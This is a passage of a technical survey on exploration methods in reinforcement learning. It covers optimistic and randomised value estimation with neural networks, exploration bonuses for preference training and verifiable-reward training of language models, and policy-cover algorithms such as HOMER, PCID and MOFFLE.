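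Li and Zhang tested the method in a linear MDP with ten states, where a formula gives the bonus. Over a million episodes, it reduced regret by 15.6 percent compared with LSVI-UCB. In AntMaze, a simulated navigation task, they used neural networks and replaced the oracle with the spread of predictions across an ensemble of Q-functions, which they describe as a heuristic.

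## Approximate optimism with neural networks

An agent that uses neural networks can rarely compute its uncertainty exactly or search its version space, so practical methods use substitutes that work with gradient descent. Some of these have guarantees for an idealised version of the algorithm, while others are supported only by experiments.

### A penalty in place of the constraint

GOLF picks the function with the highest predicted value among all those that fit the data to within a tolerance. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Maximize to Explore*, replace this constraint with a penalty. Before each episode, their algorithm, MEX, solves

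maximise max f₁(x₁,a) − η · (L₁(f) + … + L_H(f)) over all f in F,

where Lₕ(f) is the quantity that GOLF requires to be at most β at step h: the squared loss of f on past data, minus the lowest loss that any function in the class achieves on the same targets. In GOLF, all functions within the tolerance are equally acceptable. In MEX, a worse fit always costs something, at a rate η that stays fixed for the whole run. A standard Lagrangian method would also turn the constraints into penalties, but it would have to adjust their weights in an inner loop.

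A one-step problem with a separate value for each action shows what the penalty does. Suppose the agent has tried an action N times and received an average reward of m. Raising the action's estimated value from m to u adds u − m to the objective and subtracts a penalty of ηN(u − m)². The best choice is u = m + 1/(2ηN), for a net gain of 1/(4ηN), so MEX takes the action with the highest m + 1/(4ηN). If η = 0.01 and two actions average 0.6 and 0.5, the agent tries the worse one about 244 times in 10,000 rounds. This bonus shrinks faster than the usual 1/√N. The choice of η in the theory, of order 1/√K for K episodes, compensates by making the early bonuses large.

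The function f that MEX chooses may predict less than the optimal value V⋆, but only slightly. Since f scores at least as high as Q⋆ on the objective,

V⋆ − V_f ≤ η · Σ (Lₕ(Q⋆) − Lₕ(f)).

With high probability, the right-hand side is at most a small noise term minus η times the squared Bellman errors of f on past data. The negative part offsets the errors that f makes in the next episode, provided that small errors on old data imply small errors on new data. A complexity measure d, the generalised eluder coefficient, expresses how far this holds. The resulting regret is of order

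√(d · (H log(HK/δ) + log N_F) · K),

where N_F is the number of functions in the class, apart from a factor for the range of the errors. Like GOLF's bound, it grows as √K and requires realizability and a form of completeness.

The theorem assumes that the agent finds the best f. The objective has no constraints, but it is still non-convex, and the agent must still choose the functions for all time steps together. Liu, Lu and colleagues do not show that gradient descent finds the maximum.

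Liu, Lu and colleagues tested two versions of their method on simulated robots in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. The tests included sparse-reward tasks, which give a reward only when the robot reaches a target speed or position. The model-based version trains a model of the environment both to fit the data and to predict high reward for the current policy. The second objective is its only difference from MBPO, an established method. They report their results as learning curves averaged over five random seeds. The model-based version outperformed MBPO on the four sparse-reward tasks, with 100,000 to 200,000 steps of experience. The model-free version ran for a million steps and learned several sparse-reward tasks on which the standard algorithm TD3 failed.

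These programs optimise a different objective from the one in the theorem. The model-free version does not subtract the minimum, and it raises values at all recorded states instead of only the starting state. It also subtracts the average value of random actions to keep training stable. The experiments support the idea of favouring high predicted values, but the regret bound does not apply to the programs tested.

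### Optimism about one policy at a time

Much of the difficulty in global optimism comes from choosing values and a policy together. Liu, Weisz and colleagues (2023), in *Optimistic Natural Policy Gradient*, separate the two. Their agent collects episodes with its current policy π, computes an optimistic estimate Q̄ of that policy's values, and updates the policy by

new π(a|x) ∝ π(a|x) · exp(ηQ̄(x,a)).

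The policy gradually becomes more likely to choose actions with high optimistic values. PPO also improves a policy in small steps using recent data, but the optimistic values here give the agent a reason to try unfamiliar actions before it has seen any reward.

In a linear MDP with d features, the method is computationally efficient and needs on the order of d²/ε³ samples, ignoring factors of H. This is the best possible dependence on d, though not on ε. A version that discards its data after every update needs on the order of d²/ε⁴. According to Liu, Weisz and colleagues, this was the first polynomial guarantee for a purely on-policy method that has to explore. They also prove a polynomial sample bound for function classes with small eluder dimension, but they claim computational efficiency only for the linear case. Researchers have since developed optimistic actor-critic methods for low-rank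 MDPs.

### Random estimates

An agent can also explore by adding noise to its regression. In randomised least-squares value iteration, the agent works backwards through the episode as in LSVI-UCB, but it adds Gaussian noise to every target instead of adding a bonus to the result:

w̃ₕ = Λₕ⁻¹ (Σ φ · (y + ξ) + √λ · ζ).

Each ξ is an independent random number with standard deviation σ, and ζ is a vector of such numbers. The random weights w̃ₕ are centred on the ordinary estimate, with covariance matrix σ²Λₕ⁻¹. The prediction for a state and action with features φ therefore has standard deviation

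σ √(φᵀΛₕ⁻¹φ),

which is the elliptical bonus with σ in place of β. The agent never computes this quantity. It refits the function to noisy targets, and the predictions vary most where data are scarce.

A single random estimate is often too low, but the regret proof only needs it to be high often enough. Let Ṽ be the random estimate of the value at the start. Suppose that Ṽ is at least V⋆ with probability p, and that it practically never falls below some lower limit V₋. Since Ṽ − V₋ is never negative and is at least V⋆ − V₋ with probability p,

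V⋆ − V₋ ≤ (1/p) · average of (Ṽ − V₋).

The regret of an episode is the sum of V⋆ − Ṽ and Ṽ − Vπ. The second term is the overestimate along the agent's own path, as in the proof for UCBVI. The first term is at most V⋆ − V₋, which is at most 1/p times the average spread of the random estimates. The agent's uncertainty along the paths of the policies it draws limits that spread. If p is 1/6, the bound on the first term is roughly six times this uncertainty, and the bound still shrinks as the data grow.

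Long episodes require more noise. Suppose that at each of 20 steps the regression underestimates the value by s, and the noise has standard deviation s. The errors add up to 20s along the best path, but independent noise adds up to a standard deviation of only √20 · s, about 4.5s. Only about four draws in a million are then high enough to offset the errors. Multiplying the noise by √20 raises its total standard deviation to 20s, and p rises to 16 percent. The wider spread of its random estimates also makes the agent explore more than it would with a well-chosen bonus.

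This method has a regret guarantee in linear MDPs, which Liu, Lu and colleagues credit to Zanette and colleagues. With neural networks, an agent can still add noise to its targets and refit, but the formula for the spread no longer holds. Refitting a large network before every episode also takes a lot of computation.

Langevin sampling avoids the refitting by adding noise to gradient descent itself:

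w ← w − α∇L(w) + σ√(2α) · ξ,

where L is half the penalised squared loss, α is a small step size and ξ is now a fresh vector of standard Gaussian noise at each update. Instead of settling at the minimum, the weights keep moving around it. In the linear case, after enough updates, they have almost the same distribution as w̃ₕ. With a neural network, the loss can have many separate valleys, and the weights may stay in one of them for a very long time. The sampled networks then agree with one another even where other functions that fit the data equally well would disagree.

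Posterior sampling, or Thompson sampling, starts with a prior probability for each hypothesis, updates these probabilities as data arrive, and acts on one hypothesis drawn according to them. *Thompson Sampling in Online RLHF with General Function Approximation* (Feng and Fu, 2025) analyses this method for an agent that learns by comparing pairs of trajectories. The regret bound grows as √T after T comparisons, with further factors that depend on the horizon, the Bellman eluder dimension and the size of the function class. Feng and Fu also find that comparing a trajectory from the new policy with one from an older policy helps balance exploration and exploitation.

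The bound averages over environments drawn from the prior, and it requires a stronger completeness assumption that covers every possible posterior. For simplicity, Feng and Fu also assume known transition probabilities. They suggest estimating the probabilities by counting transitions, which would not work for an agent that never sees the same image twice. They describe Thompson sampling as more tractable than searching a version space, but Liu, Lu and colleagues list sampling from complicated posteriors among the methods that are hard to implement. The second description is more accurate for neural networks, because nobody has a general way to draw such samples in polynomial time.

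### Ensembles and novelty bonuses

Deep-learning practitioners imitate these methods more loosely, for example with a bootstrapped ensemble. The agent trains perhaps ten Q-networks from different random starting weights, each on its own random selection of the data. It can follow one randomly chosen network for a whole episode, as in posterior sampling, or add the spread of the networks' predictions to their average as a bonus. Both options require enough computation to train all the networks. The spread is informative only if the networks disagree on unfamiliar states, which isn't guaranteed, because networks with the same architecture and similar data may all generalise in the same wrong way.

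Pseudo-counts extend the count-based bonus to pictures. The agent trains a model that assigns a probability ρ to each picture, and checks how much this probability rises, to ρ′, after the model has seen the picture once more. For ordinary counts, ρ would be N/n and ρ′ would be (N + 1)/(n + 1), where n is the total number of pictures. Solving these two equations for N gives

N = ρ(1 − ρ′)/(ρ′ − ρ).

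If updating the probability model on a picture raises that picture's probability from 0.0100 to 0.0109, its pseudo-count N is about 11. The agent uses 1/√N as its bonus, even if it has never seen that exact picture before. Whether two pictures of the same room share a count depends entirely on how the probability model generalises.

Random network distillation (RND) computes an exploration bonus without estimating probabilities. The agent trains a network on the states visited so far to predict the output of a second network, whose weights are random and fixed. The bonus is the prediction error, which tends to be larger on inputs unlike the training data. The target is fixed for a given input, so the agent doesn't keep returning to a source of pure noise, such as a television showing static.

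The RND error measures familiarity rather than uncertainty about rewards. Suppose the target and predictor networks are both linear in known features, and the agent fits the predictor by ridge regression with λ = 1. After 99 observations of the same unit-length feature vector, the error for that vector falls to 1/100 of its initial value, while the elliptical bonus falls only to 1/10. The predictor's error shrinks like 1/N because its targets have no noise to average out. An RND bonus can therefore vanish while the agent's estimate of a noisy reward is still poor.

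*On Bonus Based Exploration Methods in the Arcade Learning Environment* (Taïga et al., 2020) compared several such bonuses on Atari games by adding each to the same Q-learning agent, Rainbow. The bonuses raised scores on Montezuma's Revenge, a game with very sparse rewards that researchers had long used to demonstrate exploration. On the other hard exploration games, they did not meaningfully outperform ε-greedy, and on easier games the methods that did best on Montezuma's Revenge often did worse than ε-greedy. Training for a billion frames instead of 200 million did not change the conclusion for the hard games. A good result on one game was therefore weak evidence that a bonus would help in general.

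### Optimistic preference training

Recent work on exploration bonuses often concerns language models. A language model writes its response one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The state is the text so far, starting with the prompt, and each token is an action. The transitions are known and deterministic, so the agent only has to find out which responses earn high reward. It can't try every response, because there are tens of thousands of possible tokens at each position.

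In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the reward comes from people or another model comparing two responses. Training maximises the average reward minus τ times the KL divergence, a measure of how far the policy π has moved from the base model π₀. For a prompt x and a response y, the best policy π⋆ satisfies

τ log(π⋆(y|x)/π₀(y|x)) = r(x,y) − V⋆(x),

where V⋆(x) is the best regularised value for that prompt. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses this identity to train the policy without a separate reward model. For two responses to the same prompt, the difference between the left-hand sides equals the difference in reward, because V⋆(x) cancels.

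Online DPO repeatedly samples responses from its current policy, collects comparisons and retrains, so it explores only by chance. *Exploratory Preference Optimization* (Xie, Foster and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with two actions in which the base model almost never takes the better one. For small τ, with constant probability, online DPO stays at least 1/8 below the optimum for ½ · exp(1/(8τ)) rounds. This is about 134,000 rounds for τ = 0.01 and 36 billion for τ = 0.005.

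Their algorithm, XPO, adds one term to the DPO loss:

minimise α Σ log π(ỹ|x) − Σ log σ(τ log(π(y⁺|x)/π₀(y⁺|x)) − τ log(π(y⁻|x)/π₀(y⁻|x))).

The second sum is the DPO loss, where y⁺ is the preferred response, y⁻ is the other one and σ is the logistic function. In the new term, ỹ is a response drawn from the base model. The identity explains why lowering the probability of ỹ is optimistic. The reward of ỹ is fixed, so a policy that gives ỹ a lower probability implies a higher value V for the prompt, and therefore higher rewards for other responses. XPO thus implements global optimism without a separate value function or a maximum over responses. The argument needs deterministic transitions, because the identity must hold for each trajectory and not just on average.

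Ignoring factors that depend on the range of rewards, XPO needs on the order of C · log|Π|/ε² comparisons, where |Π| is the size of the policy class and C is its coverability. This means that some fixed distribution, which doesn't have to be the base model, gives every response at least 1/C of the probability that any policy in the class gives it. One of the ignored factors is exponential in the largest reward, because comparisons carry little information when one response is far better than the other.

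The optimistic term makes the loss non-convex, even when log-probabilities are linear in known features. Xie and colleagues expect optimisation to get harder as τ falls, which is when exploration matters most. For a suitable α, the loss approaches the usual global optimism problem as τ goes to zero.

They tested XPO on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, with three rounds of training and the same amount of data as ordinary iterative DPO. The first two columns below are win rates in chat benchmarks, and the third is accuracy on school mathematics problems:

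| Model | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 9.1 | 9.4 | 73.5 |
| Iterative DPO | 27.3 | 24.9 | 72.9 |
| XPO | 29.4 | 27.2 | 76.0 |

XPO leads by 2.0 and 2.3 points on the chat benchmarks, and Xie and colleagues warn that win rates can differ by 3 to 4 points between training runs with different random seeds. The experiment shows that XPO is practical to run, but it is too small to establish that the bonus helps.

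Li, Oh and Li (2025), in *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF*, found a flaw in a common way of deriving such bonuses, which is to train a reward model both to fit the comparisons and to make the best regularised value high. They proved that this gives the same set of policies as training without a bonus. Comparisons determine rewards only up to a constant for each prompt, so the reward model can raise the value by adding a constant, which changes neither the fit nor the policy. With other divergences in place of KL, the bonus can even favour responses that the base model already produces often.

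The methods used in practice, including XPO, rely on approximations that avoid this failure, and Li, Oh and Li include them as special cases of a corrected family of bonuses. In their tests with the KL penalty, XPO's win rate against the starting model was 79.7 percent on Mistral, compared with 78.4 percent for DPO, but on Llama it was 72.4 percent, compared with 73.1 percent for DPO. Their own bonuses achieved win rates of up to 81.0 percent on Mistral and 75.0 percent on Llama.

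Li, Oh and Li also trained on problems where exploration should matter more, removing about 5,000 mathematics problems that Qwen2.5-7B could solve within two attempts and keeping the remaining 12,000. On three mathematics benchmarks, the average chance of at least one correct answer in 16 attempts was 56.9 percent with DPO and between 61.9 and 62.8 percent with their bonuses.

### How the base model limits exploration

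XPO's sample bound does not depend on how often the base model produces good responses, but its computing time might. Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, count the two costs separately. One is the number of rewards the algorithm asks for, and the other is the number of responses it samples. They study policies of the form

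π(y|x) ∝ π₀(y|x) · exp(⟨θ, φ(x,y)⟩/τ),

with d features and unknown weights θ, which corresponds roughly to training only the last layer of a network. Their measure of the base model is the coverage coefficient C₀, the largest value of π⋆(y|x)/π₀(y|x) over all prompts and responses. If the best policy almost always gives a certain proof and the base model gives it once in a million attempts, C₀ is about a million.

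Foster and colleagues prove that, with enough features, any algorithm must either draw at least about the smaller of C₀ and exp(R/τ) samples, where R is the range of rewards, or request rewards for a constant fraction of all possible responses. In the hard case, only one response earns high reward. The algorithm can draw from the base model until that response appears, or it can guess weights θ that make it likely, but the number of candidates for θ grows exponentially with d. Optimism can reduce the number of rewards the algorithm needs, but the algorithm must still search for that response.

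Their algorithm, SpannerSampling, comes within polynomial factors of the limit:

1. For each of a number of prompts, it draws many pairs of responses from the base model. It requests rewards only when it finds a pair whose difference in features has a large elliptical uncertainty, and then moves on to the next prompt.
2. It fits a linear reward model to the differences in reward by least squares.
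3. For a new prompt, it draws responses from the base model and accepts each with a probability proportional to exp(predicted reward/τ). It sets the predicted reward to zero where the uncertainty is still large.
4. It requests the reward of the accepted response, adds it to the data and returns to step 2.

The determinant argument from linear bandits limits how many pairs step 1 can select, regardless of how many it draws. The agent can therefore use more computation to find unusual responses without needing more rewards. Setting uncertain predictions to zero limits the computation in step 3, because about C₀ draws are then enough for one accepted response.

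The bounds on computation are still large. With d = 10, R = 1 and τ = ε = 0.1, the algorithm needs about 10,000 rewards, ignoring constants and logarithms. C₀ is at most exp(10), or about 22,000, and at that value the bound on the number of sampled responses is 2 × 10¹⁴. Foster and colleagues leave open whether the polynomial factors can be smaller.

They also prove that changing the training loss is not enough. XPO and similar methods request rewards only for responses drawn from policies of the form above. Under the randomised exponential time hypothesis, a standard complexity assumption, no such method can be efficient in both data and computation in general, even for this simple policy class and even if its running time may grow exponentially with 1/τ. The proof encodes a logical formula in the features, so that a policy of this form almost always gives a useless response unless its weights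 satisfy a large share of the formula's clauses. The theorem does not apply to SpannerSampling, because it selects and filters responses after sampling them.

Exploring token by token can make the search much easier. Suppose the base model chooses between two actions at random at each step of a 20-step combination lock. The best policy gives the correct sequence about 2²⁰ times the probability that the base model does, so C₀ is about a million, but the ratio at each step is only 2. Foster and colleagues give a second algorithm whose running time depends on this per-step ratio. It requires the best policy to have the same linear form at every token, and the agent must be able to resume from any partial response.

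### Bonuses on a model's internal representations

A language model's hidden states, the vectors it computes while processing text, can serve as ready-made features for a bonus. In *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models*, Tuyls, Foster and colleagues (2025) average the last-layer hidden states over all tokens of each response and compress the result to a feature vector h of 512 numbers. The bonus is hᵀΛ⁻¹h, the square of the usual elliptical bonus without its factor β.

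The first test of the bonus involved no training. The model generates a large pool of responses, and the algorithm repeatedly selects the one least like those already selected, then sends the selection to a program that checks the answers. For Qwen-2.5-14B, this improved efficiency by more than 50 percent on four sets of mathematics and programming problems, as measured by the number of answers checked before finding a correct one. The method doesn't save computation, because the model must generate the whole pool first.

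Tuyls and colleagues also added the bonus to the reward during training with GRPO, a common method that samples several responses to each prompt and reinforces the better ones. They measured pass@k, the probability that at least one of k responses is correct. On problems from the 2024 AIME, a US mathematics competition, Qwen-2.5-7B trained with the bonus did as well with 80 attempts as the model trained with GRPO alone did with 256. Compared with the model before this training, GRPO alone raised pass@k for small k but lowered it for large k, and the bonus prevented this drop.

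This bonus uses the formula from linear bandits, but the matrix Λ is computed from only the current group of responses, whereas LSVI-UCB computes it from all past data. A response can therefore receive the same bonus in every round, however often the model has given it before. The method rewards variety within a group, and the regret bounds for elliptical bonuses do not apply to it.

Punjwani and Goldblum (2026), in *Decoupling Exploration from Optimization in RLVR*, tested an RND bonus on hidden states from several layers. They trained three models with 1.7 to 4 billion parameters on mathematics problems with automatically checked answers. Each run had 300 updates, with 16 responses to each of four prompts. Adding the bonus to DAPO, a variant of GRPO, made the answers more diverse but slightly less accurate, and results on general benchmarks fell below those of the base model. The reward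 covers only mathematics, so training doesn't correct damage to the model's other abilities.

The remedy is to train two copies of the model. One copy, the explorer, trains with the bonus for 200 updates. The other, the student, then learns from at most 500 of the explorer's correct solutions, using only the shortest for each problem, and trains for 100 updates without a bonus. On five mathematics benchmarks, the student was more accurate on average than a model trained with DAPO alone, even when DAPO ran for four times as many updates. The student also avoided the decline on general benchmarks. Repeating the procedure for several rounds and using several explorers improved the results further.

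Even the explorer receives the bonus only for correct answers. When Punjwani and Goldblum gave the bonus for all answers, training became unstable, because the model could earn reward by producing novel nonsense. With the restriction, the bonus can't guide the model towards its first correct answer to a problem. In UCBVI, the bonus is mainly there to guide the agent before it has seen any reward.

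*On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients* (2026) surveys bonuses based on randomness, counts of final answers, RND and semantic novelty. *ExTra* (Hu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) also rewards variety among correct solutions, and restarts generation from promising partial solutions. On six mathematics benchmarks, it raised Qwen3-1.7B's accuracy over GRPO by about 5 points for a single attempt and 7 points for 16 attempts. *Poly-EPO* (Orney, Hamid and colleagues, 2026) rewards whole sets of responses for being both accurate and varied. *Exploration-Preserving Policy Optimization* (Jin, Hamdaqa and Precup, 2026) adjusts the credit each response receives, rather than adding a bonus, based on how unlikely the response is under the model and how often the model solves the problem. The last two papers both report higher pass@k.

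## Policy covers and the reachability assumption, 2019 to 2021

An optimistic agent explores and looks for reward at the same time. In 2019, researchers developed an alternative that separates the two tasks. The agent first ignores the reward and builds a policy cover, a small set of policies that together reach each state about as often as any policy could. It then collects data with these policies and computes a good policy from the data. Both stages reduce to supervised learning problems, but the proofs require every hidden state to be reasonably easy to reach.

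### Why a policy cover is enough

For a hidden state s of a block MDP, let η(s) be the highest probability with which any policy reaches s. *Kinematic State Abstraction and Provably Efficient Rich-Observation Reinforcement Learning* (Misra, Henaff and colleagues, 2019) defines an α-policy cover as a set of policies in which, for every hidden state s, some policy reaches s with probability at least α·η(s). If the best policy for reaching a room gets there 60 percent of the time and α = 1/2, the cover must contain a policy that gets there at least 30 percent of the time. The example of the robot with the camera has 100 hidden states, so a cover needs at most 100 policies for each time step.

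With a cover, the agent can optimise any reward by policy search by dynamic programming (PSDP), which works backwards from the last step. To learn what to do at step t, the agent follows a randomly chosen policy from the cover up to that step, takes a random action, and then follows the policies already learned for the later steps. As in VALOR, the policies for the later steps are already fixed, so finding the policy that picks the most rewarding action at step t is a cost-sensitive classification problem.

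The cover also limits how much classification errors can lower the value of the learned policy. A random member of a cover with N policies reaches s with probability at least αη(s)/N, and the best policy for the reward reaches it with probability at most η(s). With N = 100 and α = 1/2, the best policy therefore visits a state at most 200 times as often as the state appears in the data. An average error of Δ in each classification problem then lowers the learned policy's value by at most 200HΔ. States that are hard to reach do not weaken this bound, because the best policy rarely visits them either. The analysis needs a strong condition on the policy class, which must contain, for every choice of later policies, a policy that takes the best current action.

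### Building the cover one step at a time

Krishnamurthy describes the general scheme for building a cover as a forward algorithm. Suppose the robot already has a cover for step h − 1. It obtains one for step h in three stages:

1. It collects data by following a random policy from the cover and taking a random action. It records the picture before the action, the action, and the picture after it.
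2. It learns a representation, a function that assigns each new picture to one of N learned states.
3. For each learned state, it sets a reward of 1 for reaching any picture in that state at step h, and 0 otherwise. It then uses PSDP to find a policy that maximises this reward. The N resulting policies are the cover for step h.

The induction can start because the agent has no influence over where an episode begins, so any policy covers the first step.

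In the data from stage 1, a hidden state s at step h appears with probability at least αη(s)/(NA), where A is the number of actions. For the robot, which has four actions, this lower bound is η(s)/800. A state that the best policy reaches 20 percent of the time therefore appears at least once in 4,000 episodes on average, however late in the episode it occurs.

Stage 3 has to plan from the start of the episode, because the best way to reach a state may not start with the best way to reach any of its predecessors. Suppose "left" leads to room A and "right" to room B, each with probability 0.6, and otherwise to a dead end. "Straight" leads to A or B with probability 1/2 each, and both rooms always lead to room C. Going left is the best way to reach A and going right is the best way to reach B, but either one reaches C with probability 0.6, while going straight always reaches it.

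### What the representation must preserve

The robot has no labels for stage 2, and a poor representation can ruin the cover. If a learned state contains pictures from two hidden states, the robot can earn the full reward for reaching it by visiting only one of them. Merging two hidden states is safe if every policy reaches them in the same ratio. For example, if every policy reaches room A four times as often as room B, a policy that reaches the pair with probability 0.5 reaches A with probability 0.4 and B with probability 0.1. The policy most likely to reach the pair is then also the most likely to reach each room.

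Misra and colleagues call two pictures x′ and x″ backward kinematically inseparable if the ratio of T(x′|x,a) to T(x″|x,a) is the same for every previous picture x and action a that can lead to them. Any two pictures from the same hidden state have this property.

A popular method in deep reinforcement learning is to predict which action the agent took between two pictures. This filters out sensor noise and changing light, which do not help the prediction. But it can also discard information that the agent needs for exploration. Krishnamurthy's lecture notes give an example, taken from Misra and colleagues, in which the episode begins at random in s₁ or s₂. Dashes mark moves that play no part in the example:

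| State | Action 1 leads to | Action 2 leads to |
|---|---|---|
| s₁ | s₃ | s₅ |
| s₂ | s₄ | s₆ |
| s₃ | s₇ | – |
| s₄ | s₈ | – |
| s₅ | – | s₈ |
| s₆ | – | s₇ |

The agent reaches s₃ and s₄ only by action 1, so a predictor can identify the action perfectly without distinguishing the two states. The same is true of s₅ and s₆, which the agent reaches only by action 2. At the next step, the earlier picture reveals the action, which was 1 if the agent came from s₃ or s₄ and 2 if it came from s₅ or s₆. The predictor can therefore also merge s₇ and s₈.

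The agent then plans to reach the merged state. One policy takes action 1 in s₁ and s₃, and action 2 in s₂ and s₆. It always ends in s₇, so it earns the full reward but never visits s₈. The cover may lack a policy that reaches s₈, even though a different policy would get there every time. The agent also gets no data about what lies beyond s₈.

### PCID

Du and colleagues had already proposed an algorithm with a different prediction problem, PCID (Policy Cover via Inductive Decoding). It uses least-squares regression to predict both the previous learned state and the previous action from the current picture. The best prediction is a vector containing the probability of each previous state-action pair, given the current hidden state. All pictures from one hidden state have the same vector, so PCID can cluster pictures by their predicted vectors. It then estimates the transition probabilities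 between clusters by counting, and plans in the resulting tabular model.

The method works if the vectors of any two hidden states at the same step differ by at least a fixed margin. Deterministic transitions guarantee the largest possible margin, because each previous state and action leads to only one hidden state. In that case, PCID's bound for the robot is about 3 × 10⁸ episodes, ignoring logarithms, class sizes and constants. VALOR's is about 10²², although the two algorithms make different assumptions about their function classes.

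Random transitions can violate the margin condition. PCID also assumes a fixed starting state, and the example above shows why. Nothing happens before s₁ and s₂ that could distinguish them, so PCID would merge them. Then s₃ and s₄ would have the same predecessor and previous action, so PCID would merge them too, and so on through the rest of the table.

PCID's planning method would still find a cover in this example, but Misra and colleagues give another in which it fails because the agent needs different actions in s₁ and s₂. PCID's policies choose actions by learned state, so they take the same action in both and succeed at most half the time. After ten such stages, their chance of success is at most 1 in 1,024, while the best policy always succeeds.

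Compressing the pictures with an autoencoder, a network that learns to reconstruct its input from a short code, does not reliably help either. Suppose each picture consists of one bit that shows which of two hidden states the agent is in, and many random bits. A one-bit code that stores a random bit reconstructs the picture as well as one that stores the state bit if the two states are equally common, and slightly better if they are not.

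### HOMER's contrastive objective

Misra and colleagues' algorithm, HOMER, trains a classifier to distinguish real transitions from impostors. The agent collects two transitions, (x₁,a₁,x₁′) and (x₂,a₂,x₂′). With probability 1/2, it adds the real transition (x₁,a₁,x₁′) to its training data with label 1. Otherwise it adds, with label 0, the impostor (x₁,a₁,x₂′), which combines the start of the first transition with the end of the second. This is a form of contrastive learning, in which a model learns to separate matching examples from mismatched ones.

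The classifier has a bottleneck. It first assigns each picture to one of N codes, and its prediction depends only on these codes and the action. The best possible prediction is

f(x,a,x′) = T(x′|x,a) / (T(x′|x,a) + ρ(x′)),

where ρ(x′) is the overall probability of x′ in the data. If x′ and x″ share a code, the classifier makes the same prediction for both, whatever x and a were. For the best classifier this means that

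T(x′|x,a)/ρ(x′) = T(x″|x,a)/ρ(x″)

for every x and a. Averaging over the pictures and actions that a policy encounters shows that every policy reaches x′ and x″ in the ratio of ρ(x′) to ρ(x″), so merging them is safe.

In the example with eight states, action 1 in s₃ always leads to s₇. If s₇ accounts for a quarter of the data, the best prediction after that action is 1/(1 + 1/4) = 0.8 for a transition to s₇ and 0 for one to s₈. The classifier would lose accuracy if it gave s₇ and s₈ the same code.

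HOMER may merge hidden states that need different actions later. This does not hurt exploration, because its policies choose actions from the pictures, and the codes are used only to define rewards. Misra and colleagues tested this on a "diabolical" combination lock with ten actions and up to 100 steps. At each step the lock has two good states, usually with different correct actions. The correct action leads to one of the two next good states at random, and any other action leads to a dead end, sometimes with a small misleading reward. With 100 steps, random actions open the lock with probability 10⁻¹⁰⁰.

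The two good states have identical backward probabilities, so PCID merged them and failed on locks of every length. Within 10 million episodes, PPO solved only locks of up to three steps, and PPO with an RND bonus solved locks of up to 25 steps. HOMER solved locks of every length tested, including 100 steps.

HOMER is oracle-efficient. For the robot, it makes about 40,000 calls to a classification oracle and 20 to a regression oracle. The regression problem is non-convex because the codes are discrete, so the guarantee depends on solving it well. In the experiments, gradient descent with a smooth approximation to the codes was good enough.

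### The reachability assumption

HOMER's theorem requires a number η > 0 such that η(s) ≥ η for every hidden state s, where η(s) is the probability of reaching s under the policy most likely to reach it. The agent must know such an η in advance, because η determines how much data HOMER collects. In the diabolical lock, η is 1/2, even though random actions almost never get far into the lock.

A low-rank MDP need not have hidden states that the agent can identify from its observations. Modi and colleagues instead assume that the transition probabilities have the form

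T(x′|x,a) = Σ ψ(z|x,a) · ν(x′|z),

where the sum runs over a set of latent variables z. The environment first draws z with probability ψ(z|x,a), and then draws the next state x′ with probability ν(x′|z). Reachability means that, for every time step and every z, some policy produces z with probability at least η. In a block MDP, z is the next hidden state, so this includes the earlier definition. Mhammedi and colleagues treat the latent-variable structure as a further restriction, since the entries of a low-rank factorisation can be negative and then cannot be probabilities.

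### Where the proof needs reachability

With a limited number of episodes, PSDP is guaranteed only to find a policy that reaches s with probability at least η(s) − e, where the error e falls as one over the square root of the number of episodes. The induction requires a probability of at least η(s)/2, which is guaranteed only if e is at most η(s)/2. Suppose e = 0.005. If η(s) = 0.2, the agent has a policy that reaches s with probability at least 0.195. If η(s) = 0.004, the lower bound is negative, so the agent may have no policy that reaches s. If every state satisfies η(s) ≥ 0.01, then e is at most η(s)/2 for every state, and α stays at 1/2 from one step to the next.

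A missed state causes further errors at later steps. The data contain no pictures from states that can be reached only through it, so the classifier can give those pictures any code. PSDP cannot learn which actions to take after the missed state, so it may fail to reach other states that are easy to reach through the missed one.

These errors can grow quickly in the worst case. Suppose the agent misses every state with η(s) below 2e. With 100 hidden states per step, a policy might pass through some missed state with probability up to 200e. The error for a state at the next step can then be about 200e, which raises the threshold below which the agent misses states. After three steps, the error could be eight million times as large. Reachability prevents this growth because the agent misses no states once e is at most η/2.

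### MOFFLE and the minimax objective

HOMER's classifier has to predict how likely each next observation is. In a low-rank MDP, this would require a class of functions for μ, the part of the factorisation that depends on the next state. Modi and colleagues designed MOFFLE (Model-Free Feature Learning and Exploration) to need only a class Φ of candidate features. The expected value of a function of the next state is linear in the true features φ⋆, so MOFFLE searches Φ for features φ that fit this expectation well with a linear function, for every v in a set of test functions.

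The squared loss for one test function is

L(φ,w,v) = Σ (⟨φ(x,a), w⟩ − v(x′))².

MOFFLE removes the random variation of the target as GOLF does, by subtracting the lowest loss that any candidate features achieve:

minimise over φ, maximise over v: min L(φ,w,v) − min L(φ̃,w̃,v).

The first inner minimum is over the weights w, and the second is over both φ̃ in Φ and w̃. The maximisation finds the test function that φ fits worst, and the outer minimisation finds the features with the best worst-case fit. The test functions are linear functions of candidate features at the next step, averaged over actions and clipped between 0 and 1. Since they are built from the features in Φ, MOFFLE does not need a separate function class.

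This set of test functions is large enough for exploration. If the agent acts at random, its probability of producing a latent variable z two steps later is linear in φ⋆. The average of this probability over actions is one of the test functions. Features that fit all the test functions can therefore predict, one step earlier still, how likely the agent is to produce each z.

The linear function for each z is unknown, so MOFFLE explores every direction of the learned features. It plans a policy with a form of the elliptical bonus, φᵀΛ⁻¹φ, as the only reward, then updates Λ with the features that policy is expected to encounter. It repeats these steps until no policy can earn a large bonus. The agent follows a random mixture of these policies and then takes three random actions. The planning uses data already collected, so the agent needs to change its exploration policy only H times in total.

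After exploration, MOFFLE learns a second set of features, this time with test functions that include rewards and a maximum over actions. The agent can then use fitted Q-iteration to compute a good policy for any reward in a given class.

MOFFLE's proof uses reachability in the same way as HOMER's. Let m be the highest probability with which any policy produces z, and p the probability under MOFFLE's exploration policy. The analysis shows that

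m ≤ κp/2 + η/2,

where κ is of order dA⁴/η, up to logarithms. Since m is at least η, the last term is at most m/2, and therefore m ≤ κp. Without the assumption, m could be 0.004 when η is set to 0.01. The inequality would then hold even if p were zero, and the agent might never see z.

### MOFFLE's oracles and the cost of reachability

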